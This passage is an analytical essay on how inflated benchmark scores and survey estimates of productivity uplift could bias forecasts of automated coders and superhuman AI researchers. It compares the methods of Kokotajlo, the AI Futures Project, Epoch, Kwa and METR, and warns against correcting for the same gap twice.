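In a simplified version of the method, Kokotajlo assumes that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

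| Uplift today | Doubling time in months | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 26 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 44 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 |

Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift is roughly 1.04. It comes from METR's second productivity trial, which probably understated the benefit. Using 1.04 adds almost two years to the timeline, more than any of METR's alternative analyses of Opus 4.6 would.

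Inflated opinions can affect this calculation, though inflated benchmark scores don't directly affect it. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The earlier figure is a median from a survey of 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so the two aren't strictly comparable. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, it objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that calibrated answers are hard to get. In October, staff voting informally on Slack put their speed-up as high as 12 times, according to Infobae, and METR treated those votes as very weak evidence.

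Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias in such surveys would leave the doubling time nearly unchanged. That is right if everyone overstates uplift minus 1 by the same proportion. But if staff became more enthusiastic as the models improved, the surveys would overstate growth. His five-month doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who expect slower growth.

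### Revenue and the agreement between methods

Revenue is the other new source of evidence. In its December forecast, the AI Futures Project had described a crude way to extrapolate from revenue without using benchmark scores. If leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

The August version does use benchmarks. It fits the leading company's revenue to Epoch's Capabilities Index and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess what revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Inflation in the index doesn't necessarily distort this forecast. Suppose 5 of every 15 points are inflation. Revenue has then grown tenfold for every 10 points of real progress, but the fit still predicts the right revenue for each date as long as inflation continues at the same rate. The forecast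 would go wrong if inflation sped up or stopped, or if the guess about the required revenue was poor.

All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although Kokotajlo takes it as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and one of them, Eli Lifland, saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs. The full versions of the methods also share assumptions about compute and about AI speeding up its own development, so an error in those assumptions would affect all three.

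### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could take over AI research entirely, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters named the METR report as the biggest single influence on the change. Discarding it might therefore move the median up to three years later, though they had other reasons too.

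If inflation was steady, the report's 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capabilities index is too low. On a scale where the measured rate before October 2025 is 1, inflation of 0.2 both before and after that date would mean real progress went from 0.8 to 1.7, a 2.1-fold acceleration. The measured ratio could instead be too high if inflation itself sped up. For example, if inflation added nothing before October 2025 and 0.4 afterwards, the true acceleration would be 1.5-fold.

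METR's overall estimate, which allows for a wide range of errors, is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also cautions that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration even without inflation.

A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. The evidence on research taste depends heavily on what the test can check. In August, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on verifiable tests of research taste. Newsroom America reports that METR's November evaluations required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters who rely on the verifiable tests alone could therefore predict automated research too early, even if no model was trained on the questions.

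### Epoch's extrapolation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projects a 17-week time horizon for October 2028. This projection depends on the growth of Epoch's index and on the conversion from the index to METR's time horizons.

As with revenue, inflation in the index largely cancels out if it continues at the same rate, because the conversion was based on the inflated index. Inflation in METR's horizons carries through to the forecast, which falls from 17 weeks to 8.5 if the horizons are twice as long as they should be, and to under two weeks if they are ten times as long.

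Half a unit on the index corresponds to a factor of about six in time horizon, so the projected growth is about 2.8 doublings a year. If horizons were inflated by a constant factor of 10, any given horizon would therefore arrive about 14 months later. The paper's 95% interval extends down to 2.6 weeks, which already allows for horizons that are overstated by a factor of six.

### How much of the evidence comes from METR?

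If METR's horizons are inflated, Epoch's conversion and the AI Futures Model's original method will inherit the error. Costa tried to measure this dependence by auditing the public record up to 12 August 2026. In his sample, 52 of the 71 quantitative findings came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the sample was equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. Costa chose the sample for a study of compute and capability, so these shares don't describe all AI evaluation. But they show that a forecaster could collect dozens of results and still have little independent evidence.

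Costa also found that only seven of his 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. None of the 35 open models had a METR horizon, and none of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate. Forecasters who assume that horizons follow effective compute therefore have little recent data to test this.

One doubling on METR's old task suite corresponds to about 1.21 doublings on its new one. Leaving out any one of the seven models keeps that figure between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single model accounts for the difference. In the worked example with a 15-month wait, using the old suite's pace instead of the new one's would add about three months. Nobody knows which pace is closer to the truth, so the extra months don't measure inflation.

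### Forecasts that rely less on benchmarks

Some forecasters use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, and the AI Futures Project's review of earlier forecasts describes several of these estimates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's later model added the effect of AI automating its own development and gave 2040. With more recent data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch's GATE model gives 2034.

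These forecasts need no benchmark threshold, but inflation can still affect their estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate that progress by comparing the compute that old and new models need to reach the same capability, which they usually have to measure with a benchmark. Practice on that kind of test can make algorithms seem to improve faster than they do, as the study of training on the test task found in older open models.

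Kwa built a model that doesn't use time horizons at all. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its central equation is

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The parameter v determines how quickly automation increases as models improve. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 f was between 25% and 50%, S was growing fivefold a year and C was growing 2.6-fold a year.

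If inflated scores led someone to set f at 50% when the true value was 25%, the model would need about 23 times more effective compute to make up the difference, with v at the middle of Kwa's range. That would take 1.2 years if effective compute grew 13-fold a year. This calculation leaves out the feedback from AI helping its developers, but it agrees with Kwa's finding that f has only a modest effect. Slower automation and faster-diminishing returns to research delay the predicted date most.

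Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim for a model whose inputs he describes as educated guesses, drawn partly from other timeline models. He also couldn't test the model on past data, because AI automated little of its own development before 2025.

Expert surveys avoid explicit extrapolation, but respondents may still base their answers on benchmark news. A survey's wording can also shift its results more than any plausible amount of inflation would. In the 2023 survey mentioned at the start, two definitions of the milestone gave medians almost 70 years apart. Answers also changed considerably depending on whether respondents were given a year and asked for the probability of a milestone by then, or given a probability and asked for the year.

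### Subtracting the same gap twice

Before correcting one of these timeline models for inflation, a forecaster has to check whether its threshold already accounts for it. Suppose an automated coder needs a one-month horizon on real work, and AI models' horizons are eight times longer on METR's tasks than on real work. The forecaster can either raise the threshold to eight months on METR's tasks or keep it at one month and divide the measured horizons by eight. Doing both adds six doublings to the forecast instead of three, which makes it a year too late at four months per doubling. The roughly sevenfold gap from METR's study of project maintainers could be double-counted in the same way.

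General adjustments for error can also overlap with a discount for benchmark inflation. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He didn't say how much of that change was for misleading benchmarks. Applying the discount to his 2032 date may therefore count some of the inflation twice, while applying it to the model's own output doesn't.

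A growing gap between benchmark and real-world performance needs a different correction from a constant one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. At three doublings a year, a constant gap of that size delays the forecast date by four to six months, and a higher threshold can account for it. Naam argues instead that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months at one company is a short period for estimating a trend. But if Naam is right, a threshold adjusted only for today's gap will still give too early a date. The forecaster should then also correct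 for the gap's future growth, without subtracting its present size a second time.
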